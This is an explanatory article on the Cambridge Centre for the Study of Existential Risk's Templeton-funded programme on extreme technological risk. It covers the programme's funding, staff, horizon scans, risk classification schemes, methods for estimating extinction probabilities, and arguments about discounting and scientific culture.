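# Managing Extreme Technological Risk: the first research programme of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

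## What was the programme, who paid for it and what became of it?

Managing Extreme Technological Risk was a research programme run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers looked for a general way to spot, judge and reduce the danger that a technology might kill most of humanity or bring down civilisation, whether it was artificial intelligence (AI), an engineered virus or something nobody had yet thought of. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the programme with a three-year grant that began in October 2015, and work under the programme's name continued until about 2020. The 2024 book about it, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (World Scientific), shortens the name to METR, an abbreviation also used by an unconnected organisation that tests AI models.

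Three people founded CSER in 2012: Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair in philosophy; the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The National's *Real guardians of the galaxy*, a newspaper report from when the centre was first recruiting, traces the idea to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn told Price he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. According to the University of Cambridge, Price then introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had already written a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*. Eminent advisers, including Stephen Hawking, signed up quickly, but the first postdocs did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

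The centre's name comes from a term in philosophy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise become. Researchers at CSER have also used a plainer definition, the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Only the second definition covers a collapse from which civilisation later recovers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, such as a pandemic that kills a third of all people, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

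The programme used its own term, "extreme technological risk", for the chance, even a small one, that a technology causes a global catastrophe or human extinction. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the public summary of the grant, gives two reasons to single technology out. New capabilities might put the power to do catastrophic harm in "dangerously few human hands", and AI might take that power out of human hands altogether. In practice, CSER applied the term to nearly every global catastrophic risk except asteroids and volcanoes. Its description of the programme covers nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse as well as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

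The programme also had a hypothesis about how to organise research. CSER proposed that a single centre, where people from different disciplines worked on the risks together and kept close ties to policymakers, technology developers and other academics, would produce new insights and methods. This is plausible but hard to test, because the hypothesis as stated includes no comparison (such as the same people working in their home departments) and no measure of what would count as a new insight. Success in the larger aim would be even harder to see. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the centre, joked to The National that if CSER did its job nobody would ever know, because it would only have cut the chance of some disaster from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent.

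### The grant and its plan

Grant number 0128 was worth $2,744,668 and ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as its director. The researchers planned to begin with a preliminary model of the components needed to study and manage extreme technological risk. They would then put some of the model into practice, see what worked and what failed, and revise it. By the end they expected to understand both the present risks and how people should manage such risks in future.

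The Templeton World Charity Foundation summary does not describe the preliminary model in detail, and the programme's strands (its sub-projects) are the best guide to what the model contained. The promised outputs were scientific papers, best practices for reducing the risks, and a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood the problem. The broader hope was to substantially reduce the long-term risk that humanity's own technological success would wipe it out.

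The foundation lists eight outputs under the grant. Some are directly about extreme technological risk: a search for coming developments in biological engineering, a review of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, and a piece on the long-run development of AI. Others are much less closely related. One is a defence of the role of narrative in reconstructing the past. Two are about whether an agent who is still deliberating about an action can hold a meaningful degree of belief that she will do it, a real question in decision theory but one only distantly related to pandemic policy. CSER's own list of related work is much longer, but it doesn't show what the grant funded, because it includes recorded talks by visiting speakers and papers by outside contributors to a journal issue that one of its researchers edited.

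### An earlier project with almost the same aim

The programme had a forerunner, a two-year project called "Towards a science of extreme technological risk". Price led it, Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it, and they meant to hire up to four postdocs. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, an advertisement of April 2015, invited philosophers to apply. It linked the project to CSER's effort to develop a "general methodology for the management of extreme technological risk", a phrase the centre used again six months later when it recruited for the Templeton programme. In one subproject, the researcher would work with the economist Partha Dasgupta to examine the limits of cost-benefit analysis (judging a policy by adding up its expected benefits and costs in a common unit, usually money) and develop a version better suited to extreme risks. The Templeton programme had a strand on the same problem, also with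 Dasgupta.

It is not clear who paid for this earlier project, and CSER named no funder in the advertisement. In October 2015 CSER announced three hires from its "previous recruitment round", almost certainly the April one: Shahar Avin, Yang Liu and Bonnie Wintle. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that candidates in that round had proposed their own projects from across the centre's interests, whereas the new round was to fill specific posts on CSER's three-year Templeton project. Avin had started in September, before the Templeton grant began, so his salary presumably came from other money, at least at first.

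The source of that other money remains unidentified, and two candidates look unlikely. The European Research Council ranked a CSER application called "A New Science of Existential Risk" highly but did not fund it. Private donors supported the centre in its early days, but the gifts CSER described in the same funding update were for workshops, grant-writing, networks and publicity.

The two projects soon merged in practice, however their accounts were kept. Wintle joined in the first round, but CSER later described her field, horizon scanning, as a sub-project of the Templeton programme. The two papers on deliberation among the grant's listed outputs belong to decision theory, which was Liu's field. It seems fair to treat the 2015 project as the first stage of the programme, though a researcher's place on the team does not show that Templeton paid their salary.

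### The strands and the people

The October 2015 advertisement offered four posts: a project manager and one post each in evaluation, responsible innovation and the culture of science. Wintle was already working on horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) shows who was working on what by summer 2016, and later advertisements and reports show what changed afterwards.

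| Strand | Aim | Senior academic | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning and foresight | Detect extreme technological risks early and, where possible, match them with ways to reduce them | Bill Sutherland | Bonnie Wintle from February 2016; Luke Kemp from late 2018 |
| Evaluation | Find the limits of cost-benefit analysis for such risks, and weigh their reduction against other global priorities | Partha Dasgupta | Simon Beard (now SJ Beard) |
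| Culture of science | Ask whether the habits of science suit the long-term management of extreme risk, and how to adjust them | Huw Price | Adrian Currie, until September 2018 |
| Responsible innovation | Encourage awareness of risk among developers of powerful technologies without discouraging innovation | Martin Rees | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh; a further post advertised in 2019 |
| Disaster law | Study law and governance for disasters and risky technologies | None named | Julius Weitzdörfer |

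Disaster law had no post of its own in the October 2015 advertisement. Four new people had joined by the next summer, and three of them fit advertised posts: Beard for evaluation, Currie for the culture of science and Catherine Rhodes for project management. The fourth was Weitzdörfer, and the remaining post was in responsible innovation, which was open to applicants from governance among other fields. He may have filled that post and brought disaster law with him. But CSER never described him that way, and in 2016 it listed the responsible development of risky technologies separately, under Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees.

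Three researchers worked across these strands or alongside them. Avin, a philosopher of science who had come from Google, led a group project to classify global catastrophe scenarios by the critical systems they would damage. Liu, a logician and decision theorist from Columbia University, worked with Price on decision theory for advanced AI. Rhodes managed the programme and did her own research on biotechnology governance.

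Between September 2015 and August 2016, CSER grew from one researcher to eight. In his account of that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most of the centre's grants did not allow it to hire for administration, communications or fundraising, and that it was "heavily constrained" in these areas compared with similar organisations. He had already called the project manager's post the centre's biggest bottleneck the previous October.

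He also observed that the first grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, which he attributed partly to CSER's early leadership, reputation and opportunities. He expected later grants to bring in more people from science and technology. The imbalance mattered because the programme's hypothesis rested on mixing disciplines. The team, which included two philosophers of science, a moral philosopher, a decision theorist and a lawyer, was interdisciplinary but had little technical knowledge of AI or virology, and had to get this from partners elsewhere in Cambridge and beyond.

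His last worry was that all of CSER's funding would end in September 2018 unless it found new money. He therefore made raising funds for later years the centre's main long-term goal, ahead of further growth.

### Life after the end date

The programme continued beyond September 2018. That month CSER's *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*, an advertisement under the programme's name, offered a post funded until 31 August 2020. Kemp, who had worked on climate policy and as an economics consultant, joined the strand that autumn, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* of late 2018. Currie had just left for a lectureship at Exeter. The following spring, CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) still listed upcoming workshops on evaluation, the culture of science and horizon scanning. That summer CSER advertised for a researcher in responsible innovation,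 nearly four years after it first sought one.

In September 2019, a year after the grant's listed end, CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* described that last post as a 12-month position funded primarily by the Templeton foundation. The foundation's record of the grant shows no extension. Unspent money from the original grant may have paid for the later posts, because the programme started slowly. Wintle arrived four months into the grant, the posts advertised in October 2015 could not begin before January 2016, and CSER still described the culture of science project as "newly begun" that summer. Three years of salary for people who start late will outlast a three-year grant, and funders often let a university spend what is left. This is a guess, and the foundation may equally have supplied new money.

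By then CSER had secured funding for 2019 to 2024. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced that the money would come from a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust (which supports research at Cambridge), matching money from philanthropists and foundations, and other new grants and renewals. They described this as the shift from a "start-up" research group to an established one, but did not say how much money the centre had raised.

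At the same time, in April 2019, Rhodes became CSER's executive director, Beard became its academic programme manager, and Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to co-director and took charge of a collaboration on AI with a sister centre. World Scientific lists Rhodes as manager of the research programme itself from 2016 to 2020, so she seems to have held both jobs for a while.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation made a second grant. Its *A Science of Global Risk* gives the sum as $1,606,435, compared with $2.7 million for the first, and the dates as 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, with Rees as director. It calls Managing Extreme Technological Risk a successful "pilot project", a modest label for a programme of that size, though it fits the original plan to test part of a model and learn from it.

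The new design reflected what CSER had learned. CSER dropped the word "technological" and added natural disasters and security threats. The three strands were now forecasting and modelling, practical policy proposals, and a wider community of users. The revised hypothesis was that a science of global risk had to be rigorous and creative, open to diverse groups, and able to produce concrete proposals that fit "within the existing policy landscape". This is easier to check than the claim about one centre, because a proposal either fits existing policy or does not. The hiring reflected the new design too. Neither of the first two postdocs was a philosopher. Lara Mani was a geoscientist who had used video games to communicate volcano risk, and Clarissa Rios Rojas was a molecular biologist with experience at United Nations disarmament bodies.

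The programme's own summary of its work, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (Rhodes, 2024), did not appear until 2024. It has an introduction and seven chapters. Two chapters are on the culture of science, including Price's study of cold fusion and scientific reputation. The others cover foresight, evaluation, biological risk, responsible innovation in AI, and the step from evaluating risks to acting on them. None is on disaster law. The publisher describes the programme as "academic engineering" as well as research, and says the book covers the challenges the team faced and the lessons it drew. Most of the contributors, including Rhodes, had worked at CSER, so the book is better evidence of what the programme's people thought they had learned than of whether they were right.

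CSER has outlived both Templeton grants. Since 2023 it has belonged to Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER (2023) named the historian Matthew Connelly as director from that July, in a five-year post made possible by money from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The charity's *University of Cambridge* lists a grant of $1,000,000. Connelly left for a job at Columbia University after about a year and a half. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* then advertised the post for one year initially, to allow time to make the case for a permanent one.

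The political scientist S.M. Amadae took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The centre was hiring again in 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a post that combined research with teaching on a master's degree in the subject. In May 2026 CSER launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons, according to the university's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*.

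## How did it try to spot, classify and estimate catastrophic risks?

The programme's main tool for spotting new risks came from wildlife conservation. Bill Sutherland, the Cambridge conservation biologist who advised the foresight strand, had searched every year since 2009 for developments that few conservationists had heard of but that might soon affect nature. His group adapted the Delphi technique, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again.

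### Scanning for what few people have noticed

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the usual procedure for horizon scanning. The Templeton foundation funded Wintle's share of the work. About 25 experts worldwide spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences on their own. Each then emails the organisers two to five short summaries of issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially important. Working separately keeps one confident person from setting the agenda. A facilitator sends the full list back without names, and the participants score every issue privately, so nobody has to defer to an eminent proposer or agree with colleagues.

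The top-scoring issues form a shortlist, perhaps twice as long as the final list. Each participant takes about five issues that other people proposed and looks for evidence for and against them, so two or three people check each issue. The organisers usually pick non-specialists for this, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. Specialists can add what they know at the workshop, where the group discusses the issues one at a time, with the proposers still anonymous.

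Participants tend to favour topics that are important but familiar. To counter this, organisers can ask everyone whether they have already heard of each issue and drop the well-known ones. After the discussion, everyone scores again in private, which lets people change their minds without having to tell the group. The top 15 issues become that year's published list.

This procedure cannot correct for a badly chosen group, because people from the same circles will overlook the same things. Wintle and her co-authors therefore recommend recruiting people who think differently from one another and advertising for ideas beyond the organisers' own contacts.

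Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, applied the method to CSER's own subject. The Templeton foundation lists the scan among the grant's outputs. The 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States, proposed 70 issues, not counting duplicates. They gave each issue a single suitability score from 1 to 1,000, covering its plausibility, novelty and likely impact on society over roughly the next 20 years. Because some people score more generously than others, the organisers subtracted each participant's average from their scores and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. They then averaged the results across participants. A shortlist of 34 issues went to a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016.

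The final 20 issues included both threats and opportunities. Five seemed most relevant within five years, among them human genome editing, military funding of biological engineering and new kinds of gene drive (a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). Ten were five to ten years away, including microbes engineered to make illegal drugs and hackers tampering with digital DNA sequences. The last five were more than ten years away. One of these was a weakness in safety rules that list dangerous organisms by name, even though the danger depends on what an organism can do.

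The participants did not agree much. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.15 for the first round of scores. That is low, although it was far more than chance would produce and the 2017 paper calls it "substantial". The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11, so another 27 people could easily have produced a different list.

Selecting issues for novelty is a more awkward problem for a programme about extreme risk, because it excludes well-known catastrophic risks that nobody has prevented. The group left out the extreme danger posed by a few malicious people with growing access to resources, because bioengineers already knew about it. It also left out issues that seemed too improbable or too far off. Wintle and colleagues stress that they thought all these issues were less suited to the exercise, not less important.

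### The 2020 scan, and how the predictions turned out

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from six continents, half of them new. The group cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The new list included laboratories for hire that may not ask what an experiment is for, gene drives in farming, and the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain. At the workshop, people who had proposed an issue could not speak about it until at least three others had.

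The other change was to appoint devil's advocates without telling the rest of the group. Two people proposed more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Of the nine speculative issues, six reached the shortlist and four the final 20, which Kemp and colleagues took as a sign that the role was useful. But the nine were hardly more obscure than the rest. On average, 68 per cent of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for issues overall. Leaving out the two best-known lowers the figure to 61 per cent.

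Discussion seemed to change the ranking a great deal, since 11 of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round. The second ranking wasn't necessarily better. Some of the changes may also have come from having different voters, because 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop.

Kemp and colleagues looked back informally at the 2017 list and picked out four issues that had since developed. He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. American military funding of bioengineering had remained substantial. Researchers had engineered plants to photosynthesise more efficiently, which raised their biomass by about 20 per cent in the field. Many candidate COVID-19 vaccines came from platforms built for other diseases.

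This lists the successes but doesn't count the misses among the other 16. Even the vaccine example is only half a success, because the 2017 group put such platforms in its "more than ten years" category and they were in urgent demand within three years. Kemp and colleagues suggested pairing future scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy.

Sutherland and colleagues had already done a review of that kind for the first conservation scan. Of its 15 topics from 2009, five had clearly grown in importance about a decade later, six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Microplastic pollution was on the list, and about three-quarters of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had never heard of it, so the method can identify issues before most of its audience knows about them. But the review did not count the important developments that the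 scan had missed, and without a list made by another method, it is impossible to tell whether the elaborate procedure works better than asking a few well-read people.

### A classification by what breaks, how it spreads and who failed to stop it

A horizon scan produces a list, and lists of global catastrophes already existed. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) wanted to show what the items on such lists have in common. They acknowledge support from a Templeton foundation grant.

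Their scheme breaks a catastrophe into three parts. The first is a critical system, which if disturbed beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The second is a global spread mechanism, which turns a local failure, such as a lost harvest, into a worldwide one. The third is the human failures that let the other two happen. The table gives the main categories and applies them to one of the paper's examples, a pandemic that starts with an accidental release from a laboratory.

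| Dimension | Main categories | Pandemic from a laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|
| Critical systems affected | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | Anatomical systems, among others |
| Global spread mechanisms | Natural processes on a global scale, human-made networks, replicators | A pathogen that copies itself, helped by human networks and by dispersal through air and water |
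| Prevention and mitigation failures | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | Poor skill or perception of risk; bad incentives and too few staff or resources; weak outside monitoring and enforcement |

The critical systems form a hierarchy. People die directly when their cells or organs fail, and cells and organs depend on physical and chemical conditions such as temperature and the carbon cycle. Food supply, healthcare and other sociotechnological systems sit at the top and keep the population at its present size. The term "replicator" covers viruses, computer worms and ideas that encourage their own spread.

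The scheme shows links between risks that a plain list would not, most clearly for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. Astronomers, geologists and arms-control experts study these separately, but all three could block sunlight for years and starve people. Considering them together strengthens the case for ways of producing food without sunlight, which would help in all three cases, whereas a government that considered each alone might fund only asteroid tracking and disarmament. Avin and colleagues also hoped the scheme would help people decide which experts to call when a new threat appeared, and help researchers find combinations of system and spread mechanism that nobody had studied.

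The scheme cannot rank risks because it does not include probability. Avin and colleagues state that an intervention relevant to several risks does not automatically deserve priority, since likelihood, cost and effectiveness also matter. Their main table maps eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, and uses darker colours where more of them threaten the same system by the same route. A darker cell is not necessarily more dangerous, since splitting nuclear war into two scenarios would have darkened some cells without making the world any riskier.

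That table omits human failures. Avin and colleagues explain that this dimension needs much finer distinctions, since a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident and one caused by poor veterinary surveillance call for different policies. The omission matters because human failures are the part that governments can most directly address.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg built a rival scheme around defences. They divide a catastrophe into three stages, in which it starts, reaches global scale and then reaches everyone. The defences against these stages are prevention, response and resilience respectively. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction is the product of the chances that prevention fails, that response then fails and that resilience then fails. Halving any one of these chances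 halves the probability of extinction, which is a reason not to neglect any layer. Avin's scheme has no such rule, but it gives more detail about which systems break and deals more naturally with catastrophes that people survive. Neither scheme can be used to work out which risk is largest without estimates from elsewhere.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues moved further away from lists of hazards in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025). They argue that much of the risk comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system and interact with one another. If so, classifying scenarios one at a time will miss some of the danger.

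### Teaching a machine to sort the literature

All of these schemes need evidence, but the relevant research is scattered across fields from astronomy to virology. CSER tried to gather it through the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), which also had Templeton support. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*.

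TERRA starts with a keyword search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant to existential or global catastrophic risk. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 had been marked relevant by at least one person.

The researchers then used these labels to train a neural network on the first 200 words of each abstract from a random 80 per cent of the labelled publications, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. The network turns each word into a string of numbers that reflects its relation to the words around it, and learns which patterns go with the label "relevant". It then estimates the probability that a new abstract is relevant.

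The network's performance depended on the cut-off. With a low cut-off, it found 96 per cent of the relevant publications in the test, but only 24 per cent of those it picked were relevant. With a high one, it found half of the relevant publications, and half of its picks were relevant. Applied to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet read, the low cut-off would have left people 1,258 to check, reducing the reading by more than half but missing about 4 per cent of the relevant publications. Shackelford and colleagues thought this good enough for recommending papers or for a quick review, but not for a systematic review, which has to find everything.

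The human assessors often disagreed about what counts as existential risk. Of 1,722 publications that had at least two assessors and at least one vote for relevance, only 628 had a second vote for relevance. The 96 per cent therefore measures how well the network imitates inconsistent human judgements. It also does not cover work that the keyword search missed, including many books.

The volunteers tagged papers by type of risk under familiar headings such as AI, biotechnology and climate change, not by Avin's three dimensions, even though Avin co-wrote the paper. A list of hazards is evidently still easier to use for sorting papers. The site has lasted well, and CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* offers monthly updates from June 2019 onwards. Shackelford and colleagues hoped for something larger, a "Doomsday Database" of the probability and impact of every class of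 risk, but they admitted that it was hard to see how to develop a bibliography into one.

### How likely is the end of the world?

One obstacle to such a database is the quality of the estimates it would contain. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), another output listed by the Templeton foundation, examined 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. It rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use the method) and utility for policy and communication.

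| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project past events forward, or multiply the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
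| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but allow causes to depend on each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuse detailed models of, say, climate or influenza | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Ask one expert | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combine many separate answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
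| Enhanced solicitation | Train experts, or let them discuss and revise, as in Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything, and the most accessible ones tend to be the least rigorous. For example, two groups of researchers used toy models to estimate the chance that risky influenza experiments would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied two very uncertain numbers, the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance of an escape into the wider world, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

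Past data can also mislead. Suppose that an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting Earth each year. The chance of no impact in a century is then 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent. A researcher with a hundred years of records would probably find no impacts and underestimate the risk, so the review recommends counting near misses where records of them exist. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

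About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Surveys can also mislead, though they seem more reliable than one person's guess. For example, multiplying the median estimate of the probability that superintelligent AI will arrive by the median estimate of the probability that it would then kill everyone can give a result quite different from the median answer to the combined question.

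Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use Delphi and similar methods more, especially for AI, and to state their reasoning and uncertainty openly. They complained that weak estimates kept circulating when better ones existed. The advice is sensible, but their own ratings were also informal judgements. Structured forecasting has a good record mostly on questions whose answers later become known, and nobody can score a forecast of human extinction that way. The best forecasters in one large project also became markedly less accurate beyond 12 months.

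Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020). He argued that an analysis of probability must also deal with severity, because the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. The chance of a nuclear war, for example, is not the chance that a nuclear war ends civilisation. Beard and colleagues had said openly that they were examining only probability and that some of their sources concerned lesser disasters, but the mix of severities makes their estimates hard to compare. Baum also held that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, that better analyses will need large investments, and that researchers should design them to help people make decisions.

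Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, welcomed most of this. They objected that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be either factual or value-laden. Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a diminished future counts as a catastrophe depends on what one thinks a good future would be. They accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. This seems right, at least for the easiest improvements. They report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that few of the experts who had published estimates showed any sign of having had such training.

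## What did it argue about ethics, scientific culture and responsibility?

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, a government would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, but the programme's evaluation strand began from the suspicion that this method fails for extreme risks. In its 2015 advertisement for the strand's post, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, CSER asked for someone to study the method's limits, the ethics of future generations and the problem of "small probabilities of large payoffs".

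### What a small chance of extinction is worth

Economists usually give a future cost less weight than the same cost today, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. This makes sense for money, which people can invest, but gives strange results for lives. At 3 per cent a year, the deaths of 8 billion people 500 years from now count the same as about 3,000 deaths today (8 billion divided by 1.03 to the power of 500). At 0.1 per cent, the rate that Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics used for the passage of time alone, they count the same as about 4.9 billion. The choice of rate is partly ethical, and it can determine the conclusion before anyone has assessed the risk.

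Dropping the discount causes the opposite problem. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of the whole field, cites a low estimate of 10 million billion future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, a policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives on average, so it ranks above a policy that is certain to save 9 million people alive now. Yet nobody could tell whether a policy had cut the chance by so little.

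Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for always following this arithmetic, whatever the result. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that by this arithmetic the man should hand it over.

The total expected loss may be infinite. If a disaster ten times larger is only half as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds five times as much expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

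A further problem is that cost-benefit analysis often values a safety measure by what people would pay for it, and people not yet born cannot pay. It is also unclear whether never being born harms anyone. Partha Dasgupta, who advised the strand, took a middle position in a 2019 book on population ethics. He argued that it is permissible to give less weight to the well-being of people who might never exist than to that of people who already do. This prevents the huge number of possible future people from outweighing every other concern, but it does not settle what the weight should be.

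Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Evaluating Extreme Technological Risk*, started instead from a social contract between generations, with obligations to the past, to the future and to humanity as a whole. They had explored the least familiar of these, the obligation to the past, in a 2020 paper that imagined everyone alive agreeing to let humanity die out. They argued that this would wrong our forebears, many of whom made great sacrifices for posterity, because extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. They were responding to views on which it would wrong nobody, since everyone living has consented and the people who would have come later never exist. Their argument does not depend on an estimate of how many people might live in the future.

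A contract between generations lacks reciprocity. Contracts normally bind people who can help or harm each other, but we can ruin the lives of future people, who can do nothing to us. One can answer that each generation repays the last by looking after the next, much as people repay their parents by raising children. That explains why we owe the future something, but not how much. A minister choosing between malaria nets and a laboratory safety scheme that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction would still need a way to compare them.

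### Why science might miss the danger

The culture of science strand dealt with an earlier stage, when researchers notice a danger or fail to. In a second *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertisement, CSER hypothesised that the culture of science is "in some ways ill-adapted" to managing extreme technological risk over the long term, and that some "tweaking" of scientific practice might improve it.

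Adrian Currie developed the idea with Templeton support. His *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* compares research to a search through a space of possible answers. In a cold search, people try the answers closest to what they already believe. Almost anyone who sees 1, 3, 5, 7 will guess that 9 comes next, for example, though logic doesn't require it. In a hot search, people jump to distant answers. Currie considers people more creative the more likely they are to try answers remote from their own prior beliefs. A community of cautious people can still be creative if its members start from very different beliefs.

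Currie draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford to argue that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need the approval of their peers to get jobs and grants, and funders want to know in advance what a project will deliver. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young scientists are even less free to take risks, because only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. People who work across disciplines struggle to publish in the best journals, which prefer the core topics of a single field.

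Currie sees nothing wrong with this in much of science. But the risks from new technologies are mostly unprecedented, so researchers have few past cases to learn from and little idea where to look for answers. Careful research that stays close to existing work could easily miss them. He therefore wants a "well-adapted" science, whose incentives suit the problem it faces.

The argument is informal, and Currie doesn't measure how often incentives to be cautious have made scientists miss something important. He also admits that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Much useful work on extreme risk is cold. Tracking asteroids or recording laboratory accidents takes more patience than imagination, and such work doesn't always help an academic career either.

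Currie mostly left the remedies for later, but Shahar Avin had already proposed one in his doctoral research, awarding some research money by lottery. Reviewers can usually spot a hopeless proposal, but they often disagree about which of the good ones are best, and unusual ideas tend to do badly. Avin suggested funders screen out the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest. This would also save some of the time scientists spend writing and reviewing applications. In his computer simulations, simulated scientists explored a landscape of possible projects, and funding schemes with some random choice beat peer review when the landscape was large. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its grants for more adventurous research since 2013.

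The value of such simulations depends on how closely they resemble real science, which is hard to check. A lottery also discards whatever reviewers know about which proposals are better. It may not help the ideas of most concern in this strand, because reviewers who think a whole subject is disreputable will reject proposals on it at the screening stage, before the draw.

### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

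Huw Price thought this had happened to cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, by running a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Many laboratories tried and failed to get the same result. Within months most scientists had rejected the claim, and the subject soon became an embarrassment.

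In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, a version of his chapter in the programme's book, Price (2022) says that cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap". Scientists who take the subject seriously risk their reputations, so few look at new results. Those who ignore the results say that cold fusion is pseudoscience, which they believe because the experiments failed in 1989, so new experiments cannot change their minds.

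Price's argument rests on the philosopher Heather Douglas's principle that the evidence people should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so it doesn't depend on cold fusion being real. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain because it is far worse to send home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Looking into cold fusion wastes a little money if the claim is false, but ignoring it could deprive the world of a source of clean energy if the claim is true. Wrongly dismissing a warning about a new technology could do far more harm.

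In 2012 Price told Martin Rees that some of the topics they wanted CSER to study seemed "a bit flakey" to other people, and they hoped Cambridge's name would make those topics more respectable. In 2017 CSER held a workshop where several researchers, whom the organisers called "our mavericks", spoke about their experience in controversial fields such as nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

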